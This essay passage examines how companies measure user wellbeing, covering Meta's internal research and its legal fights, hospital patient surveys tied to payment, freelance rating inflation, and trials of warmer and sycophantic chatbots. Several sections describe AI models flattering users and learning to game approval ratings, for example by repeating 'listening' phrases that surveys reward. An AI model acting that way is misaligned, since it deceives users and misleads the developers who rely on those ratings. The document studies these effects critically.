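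Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential. Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, which required the District to show only probable cause. She said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice for such a purpose. Meta told Bloomberg that these were "routine, appropriate" discussions between lawyers and their client, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

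Federal judges in California have been less receptive to this argument. In January 2026 one refused to apply the exception to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a magistrate judge rejected a similar attempt by state attorneys general (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had argued for overturning it. That test is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the judges agreed with Williams.

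A trial that August might have resolved more. Four states planned to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The Daily Journal reports that the judge refused to bar all of this testimony in advance. But less than ten days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and denied the allegations. The privilege rulings and the settlement leave open whether Mercury's method was flawed and whether legal advice changed any study's results.

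Lawyers have reason to worry about such research, because whatever a researcher writes about harm may later become evidence. A company that never measures harm avoids that risk. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). This concern may be sincere, but it applies mostly to unwelcome findings. If the people who manage a company's legal risk also decide what it studies, they will tend to prefer studies that can't find much.

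### The 2020 partnership

The 2020 deactivation experiment was part of a larger project on the American election, in which Meta gave up much of this control. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside academics and picked the other 15. None of the academics took money from Meta. As Allcott and colleagues explain, the academics had final authority over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block any result. NORC ran the surveys instead of Meta.

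The team registered its first plan on September 22, the day before Meta deactivated the accounts, and the final version on November 3, the day before the last survey opened. No one could therefore have dropped the questions about happiness, depression and anxiety from either version after seeing the answers to that survey. The researchers disclosed six small departures from the plan, most of them made because the available data differed from what they had expected. Meta promised to place data without identifying details in a University of Michigan archive, where other researchers could rerun the analyses.

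Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and interviewed 41 people on the two teams. He concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model, for reasons he explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

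Wagner's main concern was access to data. The academics never had users' raw data on their own computers. They checked the code, and Meta researchers ran analyses while sharing their screens. For one paper, the academics asked for network data, which shows who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After the journal *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

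Meta also limited what the academics could test. They could switch off accounts or show people a chronological feed, but they could not invent new features that might improve Facebook for its users. This seriously restricts research on wellbeing, because removing the whole product doesn't show which changes would help the people who keep using it.

The order of publication may have mattered too. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. After the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Wagner noted that the order could have been innocent, since those experiments were the quickest to analyze and the most likely to get into a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, but he thought Meta had guided the choice.

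The academics had control over the papers, but not over how Meta described them. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He also wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought some of his claims went further than the papers, and *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested. The public could then compare the statement with the papers, which was not possible with Mercury.

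| Did the arrangement protect this decision from the company? | Project Mercury | Youth study | 2020 partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | No | No, according to the researchers' messages | Mostly, but Meta refused new features |
| Sample | Not reported | Not reported | Partly; Meta drew the sample |
| Duration | Not reported | No, according to the researchers' messages | Mostly, within a tight election timetable |
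| Analysis | Not reported | Not reported | Mostly, but Meta held the raw data |
| Release | No, according to the plaintiffs | Not reported | Yes, within privacy and legal limits |
| Money for another study | No | Not reported | No; Meta paid |

### What a firewall needs

The people who measure wellbeing should report to someone whose success does not depend on the product, such as a board committee or an outside institute. The youth study suggests that they also need some independence from the legal department. Lawyers must still be able to stop a study that would break the law or expose private data. A company could require them to give written reasons, and let an outside committee overrule them when the only reason is that the findings might be embarrassing.

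Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from dropping an awkward question after seeing the answers, but not from leaving it out of the plan. The company could therefore register each study when it starts designing it, with a first list of questions, and record every later change. If it then stopped the study, outsiders would at least know that the study had existed and could ask why it was abandoned.

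A guarantee of publication also needs a deadline. The partnership's first wellbeing results appeared in April 2025, more than four years after the last survey. Both Facebook and Instagram had changed by then, so the delay alone meant the findings were not of much use.

The product team must not be able to cut the survey's funding either. Wagner thinks this kind of research should not depend entirely on the company for funding. If outside funding isn't possible, the company could pay for several years at once, so that it can't punish an unwelcome result by canceling the next survey. At $25 per answer, the 12,600 answers needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD would cost $315,000. Ten annual surveys would cost a little over $3 million, plus staff, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size.

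The 2026 settlement may provide something like this. Scientific American reports that it calls for a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, and Meta intends to share data with the foundation, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The foundation's independence will depend on whether Meta can refuse requests for data and who chooses the questions.

### What a firewall costs

Independent researchers know the product less well than company staff do, and may not know which records exist or what to ask for, as the mix-up over network data showed. The academics in the partnership learned a great deal from Meta's staff about how the company collects and stores its data, and Wagner found those staff eager to help with questions of method. The two sides often disagreed, and the academics made the final decision. That arrangement seems sensible because it uses the staff's knowledge without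 giving them a veto.

Refusing the company's money also limits who can take part. The American academics could afford to work unpaid and to hire assistants and a public relations firm with money from their universities. Wagner pointed out that many researchers in other countries could not. A firewall that relies on unpaid work will favor well-funded professors, so it would be better for an independent foundation to pay the researchers.

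A more serious problem is that nobody has to act on what the researchers find. Under the partnership's original rules, Meta employees outside the research team could not see the results until a few weeks before publication. This prevented executives from interfering, but it also kept useful findings from product teams. Wagner thought the long wait had made major changes before the 2024 election less likely. The partners later relaxed the rule for unpublished papers.

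The settlement provides for an outside auditor who can inspect Meta's raw data and internal documents and report directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it may ignore the auditor's other recommendations. The auditor checks whether Meta has made the changes it promised, not whether teenagers are better off. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, told Bansal and Hendrix that the harm young people experience "must be independently measured". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objected that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the data.

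A company could instead promise to respond publicly to each wellbeing result within, say, 90 days, explaining what it will change or why it will change nothing. This is weaker than making the result binding, but it gives the product team less reason to optimize for the survey.

### Who measures wellbeing at AI companies

In OpenAI's trial with MIT, as in the 2020 partnership, outside academics worked with the company's own researchers. In its publications on that trial, on sycophancy and on its launch checks, OpenAI does not say whether the staff who do the measuring report to the people responsible for ChatGPT's growth, or who can overrule them.

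The Meta settlement does not cover AI companies, though Jennifer King, a policy researcher at Stanford, thinks it puts them "on notice" about protecting children. These companies could disclose their own arrangements without revealing user data or trade secrets. They would only need to state who chooses the wellbeing questions, who sees the answers first, and whether the researchers may publish without permission. Stating whether the researchers can stop a launch would also help, since OpenAI released HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, despite some testers' doubts.

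## When the independent score carries money: hospital surveys and freelance ratings

American hospitals have little control over the national survey of their patients, because a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), writes the questions, sets the rules for asking them and publishes the results. But CMS also uses the results to decide part of what Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays each hospital, so hospitals have a financial reason to raise a score they aren't allowed to influence directly. Something similar happened on an online marketplace for freelance work, where buyers' private opinions of workers began to count toward a public score.

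### The hospital survey

CMS calls the survey HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps"), short for Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems. Its 32 questions cover matters such as how well nurses communicated and how clean the hospital was. They measure patients' experience of care, which is narrower than wellbeing, but few user reports have such elaborate protection. CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024) describes the procedure for patients discharged since January 2025:

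1. Every month, the hospital or its survey firm draws a random sample of adults who stayed at least one night. A hospital must collect at least 300 completed surveys a year, or survey every eligible patient if it is too small for that.
2. The first contact, by mail, phone or email, comes between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. Nobody may survey patients while they are still in the hospital.
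3. The survey closes 49 days after the first contact.
4. CMS adjusts the scores for the survey method and for the kinds of patients each hospital treats, then publishes a year of results at a time.

CMS based its first adjustments for survey method on a 2006 experiment that randomly assigned 27,229 discharged patients from 45 hospitals to four ways of answering, none of them online. It has since run further experiments and has used updated adjustments for patients discharged since January 2023, according to CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024). Hospitals may run the survey themselves with permission, but 18 approved firms conducted 99.98 percent of the surveys in the second quarter of 2025, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026). The staff who care for patients must not learn which patients answered.

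CMS also forbids coaching. Hospitals may tell patients that a survey might arrive and encourage them to complete it, but they may not offer rewards for answering, show patients the questions in advance or ask them why they gave a low score. Staff can't wear buttons that display "Always" or "10", the most favorable answers. Even a poster with the words "Our goal is to always address your needs" breaks the rules. CMS can withhold the results of a hospital that violates its rules and reduce the hospital's annual payment increase.

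These rules close most of the presentation route, but some openings remain because the hospital chooses and pays the survey firm and supplies the list of patients. The survey also excludes patients who died or were discharged to a nursing home or hospice, so it misses many of the sickest.

The response rate has fallen by almost a third since the early years. The 2019 figure comes from *National HCAHPS Response Rates Continue to Fall* (2021), published by the healthcare survey firm PRC, and the others come from CMS's summaries of results for 2008, 2009 and 2026.

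| Patients discharged | Response rate |
|---|---|
| October 2006 to September 2007 | 32% |
| July 2007 to June 2008 | 34% |
| January to December 2019 | 25% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 23% |

Part of the solution is to try harder to get patients to respond. CMS's *HCAHPS Response Rate by Survey Mode* (2024) reports that, for patients discharged in 2022–23, hospitals that used only mail had an average response rate of 22 percent, while those that mailed first and then phoned averaged 32 percent.

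It is less clear how much the missing answers distort the scores. PRC found that hospitals with higher response rates tend to have better scores, but that may be because well-run hospitals are better at getting replies. Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues tested this in *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates, but Response Rates Do Not Affect HCAHPS Scores* (2025). They randomly gave patients either the 32-question survey or one with 59 questions. Fewer people answered the longer survey, but the scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that losing people to a long questionnaire does little harm, but it doesn't show that the three quarters of patients who ignore even the short one had experiences similar to those who answer it.

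### Higher scores with nothing to check them against

CMS first published hospitals' HCAHPS scores in March 2008 and began tying payments to them in October 2012. The payment program covers about 3,100 hospitals, according to CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*. Medicare withholds 2 percent of their base payments for inpatient stays and redistributes the money according to performance. HCAHPS makes up 25 percent of the performance score, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024). Patients' answers therefore affect roughly 0.5 percent of these payments, or about $500,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million.

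Payment depends on the share of patients who give the most favorable answers, which for the overall rating are 9 and 10. A hospital can therefore earn money by raising a contented patient's rating from 8 to 9, but not by raising a miserable patient's rating from 1 to 8.

National scores have risen since the survey began:

| Most favorable answers | 2006–07 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with nurses | 73% | 80% | +7 points |
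| Communication with doctors | 79% | 80% | +1 |
| Cleanliness | 68% | 74% | +6 |
| Information at discharge | 79% | 86% | +7 |
| Overall rating of 9 or 10 | 63% | 72% | +9 |
| Would definitely recommend | 68% | 71% | +3 |

Some of this improvement is probably real. Public scores were meant to make hospitals pay attention to things like cleanliness, and a cleaner ward is better for patients whatever the hospital's motive. But the overall rating rose three times as much as the share of patients who would recommend their hospital. If patients had simply become more satisfied, the two should have risen by similar amounts.

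The comparison over time is also rough. The early figures cover 2,565 hospitals and the recent ones 3,949, many of the first hospitals took part voluntarily, and CMS has since updated its adjustments. The more basic problem is that HCAHPS was itself the independent measure. Once CMS attached money to it, hospitals had a stake in the result, and there was no second national survey without stakes to check it against. Kentucky's schools had such a check in the federal test, which exposed their inflated scores.

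### The dispute over pain

A hospital can follow every survey rule and still raise its score by changing how it treats people. The payments are meant to encourage this, and they work well as long as patients can recognize good care. Pain treatment is a harder case because a drug that relieves pain today may lead to addiction later.

HCAHPS originally asked patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain" (quoted in *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients*). During the opioid epidemic, many doctors worried that these questions pressured them to prescribe opioids. A patient who was refused them might give a worse answer, and the hospital might then lose money.

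The American Hospital Association (AHA) asked CMS to temporarily remove the pain questions from the payment formula. It still wanted CMS to ask about pain and publish the results, and eventually to return redesigned questions to the formula. Hospitals had a financial interest in removing measures they might score badly on, but an industry that only wanted to escape scrutiny would probably have asked for more than this.

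In November 2016, CMS agreed to remove the questions from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018, though it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing (CMS, 2016). The scores remained public, as the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) noted at the time.

A 2017 study gave some support to CMS's view of the evidence. In *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores...*, Lee, Hu and Brummett used insurance claims to measure the opioids that 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals obtained in the 30 days after discharge. They then divided the hospitals into five groups by the average amount. The pain score was 69.5 in the group that prescribed least and 69.1 in the group that prescribed most, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*.

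So hospitals that sent people home with more opioids did not seem to benefit. But this is a weak test of the doctors' worry. The survey covered pain during the stay, while the study counted drugs obtained afterwards. Comparing whole hospitals can also hide individual reactions, since a hospital where most patients are content may still get terrible ratings from the few it refuses opioids. Doctors might also have prescribed more because they believed it would help their scores, even if they were wrong. To test that, researchers would need to compare the prescribing of doctors who faced the payment rule with that of similar doctors who didn't.

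CMS's decision seems reasonable despite the thin evidence, because addiction can ruin a life and dropping the questions from payment did little harm while the scores stayed public. From January 2018, CMS replaced the old questions with new ones about how staff communicated about pain, and in October 2019 it removed those too. This removed any remaining pressure but also ended the main national record of how patients thought hospitals handled their pain. A company in the same position could remove a question from its targets but keep asking it privately, so it would still notice if things got worse.

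The pain questions raise a problem similar to flattery, since a patient may sincerely praise a doctor for a prescription that will harm them. Surveying patients weeks later through an outside firm doesn't help if they haven't discovered the harm by then.

### Why freelancers' ratings kept rising

On the freelance marketplace, buyers became more generous in their ratings. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. They studied one of these, a large freelance marketplace, in detail, using more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years.

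Ratings there could have risen because the platform attracted better workers or because bad ones left. Buyers may also have given higher ratings without being any more satisfied, which the researchers call reputation inflation. To separate the two explanations, they compared the stars with signs of satisfaction that buyers had less reason to exaggerate, including the wording of written reviews. If similarly worded reviews come with more stars than they used to, buyers have lowered their standards.

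As an invented example, suppose the average rating rises by one star, and reviews with the same wording came with 4.2 stars in the early years but come with 4.6 now. Lower standards would then explain 0.4 stars, or 40 percent of the rise, and the other 60 percent could be better work. In a 2017 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues attribute at least 35 to 45 percent of the actual increase to lower standards. Estimates from written reviews probably understate the effect of lower standards, because workers and future buyers can read the reviews too, and buyers may have become kinder in their words as well as their stars.

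The other sign came from private feedback, which the platform collected from buyers and did not show to workers. Buyers were candid in this feedback, and their private ratings did not rise as the public ones kept climbing. After the platform started using the private feedback in a public score, those ratings began to inflate too.

This is the most persuasive part of the study. A slow rise over ten years has many possible causes, but the marketplace and the people using it didn't suddenly change on the day the feedback became public. The platform did not randomize the change, so something else it did at the time could have contributed, but the timing fits the researchers' explanation well.

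The paper's explanation is that buyers don't want to harm the person they are rating. A 4 does no damage when the average is 4.0 stars, but someone can lose work over it when the average is 4.8. Kind buyers therefore rate a little above the average, which pushes the average up. If the typical buyer gave 0.2 stars more than the previous year's average, ratings would go from 4.0 to 5.0 in five years without any change in the work. Everyone would then have the top score, and new buyers couldn't use it to compare freelancers.

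Fear of retaliation may also have played a part, since workers rate buyers on the same platform. Private feedback protects against both this fear and guilt as long as it doesn't affect the worker. Reporting only an average reduces the fear of retaliation, but buyers who know their answers count can still feel guilty about them.

A company that surveys its users privately could make the same mistake as the platform. If it tells users that their answers are only for research and later uses those answers to award bonuses to the product team, it has broken a promise, and users may answer the next survey less candidly. Earlier answers would then be a poor baseline for later ones.

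### What slows the decay

Ratings on the freelance marketplace suggest that insulation can fail quickly once an answer has consequences. HCAHPS, the hospital survey, is more encouraging. Its scores have been public since 2008 and have affected hospital payments since 2012, yet only 71 percent of patients would definitely recommend their hospital, which leaves plenty of room for a good hospital to stand out. Several features of the survey may explain why hospitals have not pushed scores close to the maximum.

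Each answer matters less when a score combines more of them. If a freelancer has a perfect average from five jobs, a rating of 3 lowers it to 4.67, and the buyer can see the drop. At a hospital with 300 surveys, one patient who answers 6 instead of 10 lowers the share of top ratings by a third of a percentage point. The patient has little reason to feel guilty, especially as the score is for the hospital and not a particular nurse.

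Aggregation also makes it hard for the hospital to learn what raises the score. The scores published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million surveys at 4,349 hospitals, or roughly 530 each. Suppose a new way of greeting patients raises the share of top ratings from 72 to 75 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, a hospital would need about 7,000 answers, half from patients who got the new greeting, and the average hospital would take 13 years to collect them. CMS discourages hospitals from using the scores to compare wards or individual staff, partly because each would have too few answers to be measured well.

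Delayed publication also helps protect the survey. CMS did not publish scores from patients discharged in 2025 until the autumn of 2026. But hospitals can get unofficial results from their survey firms before then, so the protection is weaker than those dates suggest. Hospitals can also pool what they learn or hire consultants who have worked with hundreds of other hospitals.

Changing a survey's questions makes old ways of gaming it less useful. The 2025 revision of the hospital survey added eight questions and removed five, according to CMS's *What's New* (2026). New measures cover how well staff coordinated care, how restful the hospital was and whether patients received information about symptoms. Results on these measures can't be compared with earlier years.

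The revision also makes it possible to compare questions that affect payment with questions that don't. Hospitals began asking the new questions in January 2025, but the answers will not affect payment until the 2028 performance period, according to PRC's *HCAHPS Survey Changes for January 2025*. Until then, patients will answer both kinds of question on the same form. If scores on the questions that affect payment rise much faster, some of that rise is probably due to the money. Hospitals may also really improve the things they are paid for and neglect the rest, so the gap would be only a rough measure of inflation. A company could make the same comparison by keeping a few questions in its survey that never count towards anything.

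CMS could slow the decay further by using the survey as a veto, paying every hospital in full if its score is above a floor. At present nearly every hospital can earn more by raising its score. If scores followed a bell curve with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 6, and the floor were 60, only about 7 percent of hospitals would be below the floor or within three points of it. The others would have little to gain from pleasing patients in ways that don't help them. They would also have less reason to improve, so CMS might not want to do this. For individuals, a veto can backfire, since buyers may be even less willing to give a low rating that could get a freelancer removed from the platform.

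### Where an automatically tuned product differs

These protections depend partly on how slowly hospitals learn from their surveys. A chatbot with 100,000 ratings a day could collect the 7,000 answers in the example above in less than two hours. Training can also link each rating to the exact reply being rated, whereas a hospital patient gives one set of answers about a stay that involved dozens of people. A company could restore some of the delay and aggregation by giving its product team only a quarterly average for the whole product. It would also have to keep individual answers out of the training system, or the average would offer little protection. This problem is separate from the way a sample becomes less reliable statistically when it is reused, because the ratings can mislead even if every user is new.

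A hospital doctor can also refuse to write a prescription they think is dangerous and accept a bad rating, and their professional duty and license give them reason to do so. A training process that rewards approval has no such restraint unless the company builds one in. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently acted as one until changes in April 2025 weakened it.

The freelancers' problem may be milder for a chatbot, because most users don't believe that a thumbs-down will make anyone lose a job. Guilt could still affect the ratings of people who have grown attached to a companion chatbot and don't want to hurt it or see it changed.

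Coaching is harder to forbid in a model than in a hospital. CMS can tell a nurse not to wear a button, and it can visit survey firms to check that they follow the rules. But a model rewarded when people report that they "felt listened to" might learn to keep telling them that it is listening, without any employee deciding that it should. CMS bars hospitals from displaying a nearly identical message, "Let us know if we are not listening carefully to you." A company could adopt a similar rule and enforce it by searching conversations for the wording of its survey. If those phrases become more common after an update, they may explain some of the gain in the company's scores.

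## A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

A chatbot can get people to say they felt listened to by behaving like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave British adults warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot for a month. They collected ratings after every conversation, as a company might, and gave people standard health questionnaires at the start and the end. People who used the warmer versions gave better ratings but ended the month in about the same health as those who used the colder ones.

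This study is the closest direct comparison so far between a chatbot's ratings and its users' health. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the trial of AI advice. They hosted the model themselves, so its maker, Meta, had no control over the questions.

### Five levels of warmth

The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that anyone can download and modify. They counted a reply as relationship-seeking if, for example, it joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed human experiences or confided in the user. To control how much of this the chatbot did, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's activations (the values it computes while processing text). They built it as follows:

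1. Language models wrote conversations in which each reply had a warm version and an impersonal one, which gave about 16,000 examples.
2. The researchers searched for a vector that made the warm replies more likely when they added it to the activations, and the impersonal replies more likely when they subtracted it.
3. They multiplied this vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which produced five chatbots, from the coldest to the warmest.

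New activations = original activations + multiplier × vector

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25 points.

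The vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. In tests from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9 to 88.6 percent. The people who got the warm versions therefore probably got more flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single session and answered the health questions again about a month later. Completion rates were 89 percent in the main trial and 87 percent in the second. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a summary of earlier conversations.

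The health questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

### Ratings and health side by side

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the month-long trial. Differences in points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | When people answered | Warm minus cold (95% interval) |
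|---|---|---|
| Likeable | After each conversation | +7.40 points (5.35 to 9.45) |
| Engaging | After each conversation | +5.44 points (3.42 to 7.46) |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.22 points (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Positive mood | After each conversation | +2.89 points (1.67 to 4.12) |
| Felt understood | Weekly | +10.34 points (p < 0.001) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.04 points (p < 0.001) |
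| Expect to seek AI companionship | End of month | +5.83 points (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Emotional health | End of month | −0.02 SD (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| Social health | End of month | +0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13) |

The health results do not rule out an effect of warmth. Judging by the intervals, the trial could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.12 SD or larger, which is twice the improvement from leaving Facebook.

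The timing of the last questionnaire may also have favored the warm versions. People filled it in during their final session, after one more conversation, and warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood. That mood could have hidden a small harm to health. A survey a few days later would have avoided the problem.

People who used the warm versions also came to see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points, and were more inclined to say that AI in general seems conscious, by 11 points. Both shifts could affect how they answer later surveys.

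### What a developer would have chosen

A developer who tried the five versions for a day and launched the one with the best ratings would probably have picked the +0.5 version, since ratings over the month peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the warmest setting. People were also most attached to the +0.5 version and sorriest to lose it.

Waiting for later ratings would have shown a smaller advantage for the warm versions but probably led to the same choice. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold ones. If both trends had continued, the advantage would have disappeared within another two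 or three weeks, but the trial ended before then.

Asking people how helpful the chatbot was would have improved the short survey without any delay. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and this barely changed during the month, so the developer could have learned early on that warmth made the chatbot more pleasant without making it more useful.

Given the results on the health scales, the developer could not truthfully claim that a friendlier chatbot improves people's health, but would also have no health reason to choose a colder one.

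The attachment measures do give a reason for caution. People in every group became sadder about the week's conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. But most of the increase came in the fourth week, when the question about conversations being "finished this week" meant something different because people were about to lose the chatbot for good.

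The researchers also measured behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44 percent did so, compared with 28 percent after a single session. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but the warm versions as a group did not differ significantly from the cold ones because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, possibly out of curiosity.

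Kirk and colleagues go further, describing 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking fell. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 20 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. "Dependency" seems too strong a word, because the method counts any rise in sadness paired with any fall in liking, however small. Average liking was also already falling for the warm versions and rising for the cold ones. The pattern doesn't show that anyone was unable to stop, though it may be an early warning.

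A company that judges a product by how many people return might see a stronger wish for AI companionship as a success rather than a warning. To avoid this, it would have to decide before the trial which results would count against a launch.

### Emotional conversations and political ones

Topic had a clearer effect on health than warmth did. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 SD (0.02 to 0.17).

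After one conversation, however, people rated emotional discussions 2.6 points more likeable and 2.7 points more engaging than political ones. A developer who used those ratings to decide which topic the chatbot should encourage would have chosen the one with the worse health result. Averaged over the month, helpfulness ratings were 4.3 points lower for emotional conversations, so in this case they agreed with the health scale.

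The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this comparison is causal, but it can't show whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with people from the single-session trial. Emotional health was 0.16 SD better after a month of political conversations than after a single one, while a month of emotional conversations made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them.

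That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other. Someone who signs up for 20 sessions may differ from someone who signs up for one. The month-long group also earned more money, had a daily routine and heard from the researchers every week. Any of these differences could have improved their mood, though these differences can't easily explain why only the political group did better.

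Chance may also have contributed. The advantage of political over emotional conversations is about 0.15 SD when each group is compared with its single-session counterpart, but only 0.09 SD in the direct randomized comparison. The remaining 0.06 SD presumably comes from a difference between the two single-session groups that was not statistically significant, so the direct comparison is safer to use.

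### Why the points and SDs can't be subtracted

The likeability gain of 7.40 points has to be converted to SD before it can be compared with the change of −0.02 in emotional health and the difference called a Goodhart gap. The conversion requires the spread of the ratings between people, which anyone could calculate from the trial's public data. The gain would be 0.37 SD if that spread is 20 points and 0.25 SD if it is 30.

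The size of a standardized effect also depends on which spread the researcher divides by. In Google DeepMind's five-day study of personalized chatbots, people's sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points with each session, which Akbulut and colleagues report as 0.19 SD. They divided by the variation left over after allowing for each person's own level and trend. Judging by the study's standard errors, the spread between people was about twice as large, and dividing by that would give roughly 0.09 SD.

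Likeability and health are different things even when measured in the same unit, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of how much health should improve when a rating rises for good reasons. Suppose that a gain of 1 standard deviation (SD) in likeability normally brings a gain of 0.10 SD in emotional health. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, the warm versions' advantage is 0.30 SD and the expected gain in health is 0.03 SD, which is well within the trial's interval. On this assumption, the ratings might not have been misleading, and the trial might have been too small to detect the benefit.

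The trial does rule out the much stronger claim that the 0.30 SD is a gain in wellbeing. A company that reported it as one would be wrong by at least 0.24 SD, going by the top of the interval for emotional health. Testing whether the ratings have any value as a surrogate would take several trials like this one, with different changes to the chatbot, to see whether the changes that raise ratings more also improve health more.

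### A short, paid month with an older model

The researchers made this chatbot warmer by a fixed amount and measured how users' ratings changed, but they didn't train it on those ratings. A company that did might find other ways to raise them, and the gap could be larger. Commercial models already seem to be getting warmer. In the researchers' tests of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the researchers' chatbot would be with a multiplier of 0.27.

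Llama 3.1 was already an older model when the trial began in April 2025, and today's chatbots are far more capable. People might grow more attached to a more capable one, or get more real help from it. The twenty conversations were also brief, at 5 to 10 minutes each. They total 100 to 200 minutes, which a devoted user of a companion app could spend in a weekend.

The participants matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, which makes the averages more representative, but harm to a minority may not show up in them. Before the trial, 8 percent were using AI at least weekly for companionship or emotional support. If that group alone had lost 0.50 SD, the effect on the average would still fit within the trial's interval. The researchers also looked for groups that reacted differently to the combination of warmth and emotional topics. None of their 104 tests was significant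 after correction, but detecting such differences takes far more people than comparing averages.

Paying participants limited dropout, but it probably also kept people talking to chatbots they would otherwise have abandoned. Ordinary users can leave when they get bored, or talk for as long as they like if they become attached. The trial may therefore have given bored users too much exposure and attached users too little. Participants also received educational material every week, which might have reduced any harm.

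### Flattery may not wear off

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, includes a three-week trial that separates flattery from friendliness better than the steering vector did. The researchers gave every chatbot the same instructions on tone and changed only how it responded to people's opinions. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many about questionable plans, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

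People rated the sycophantic version as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups.

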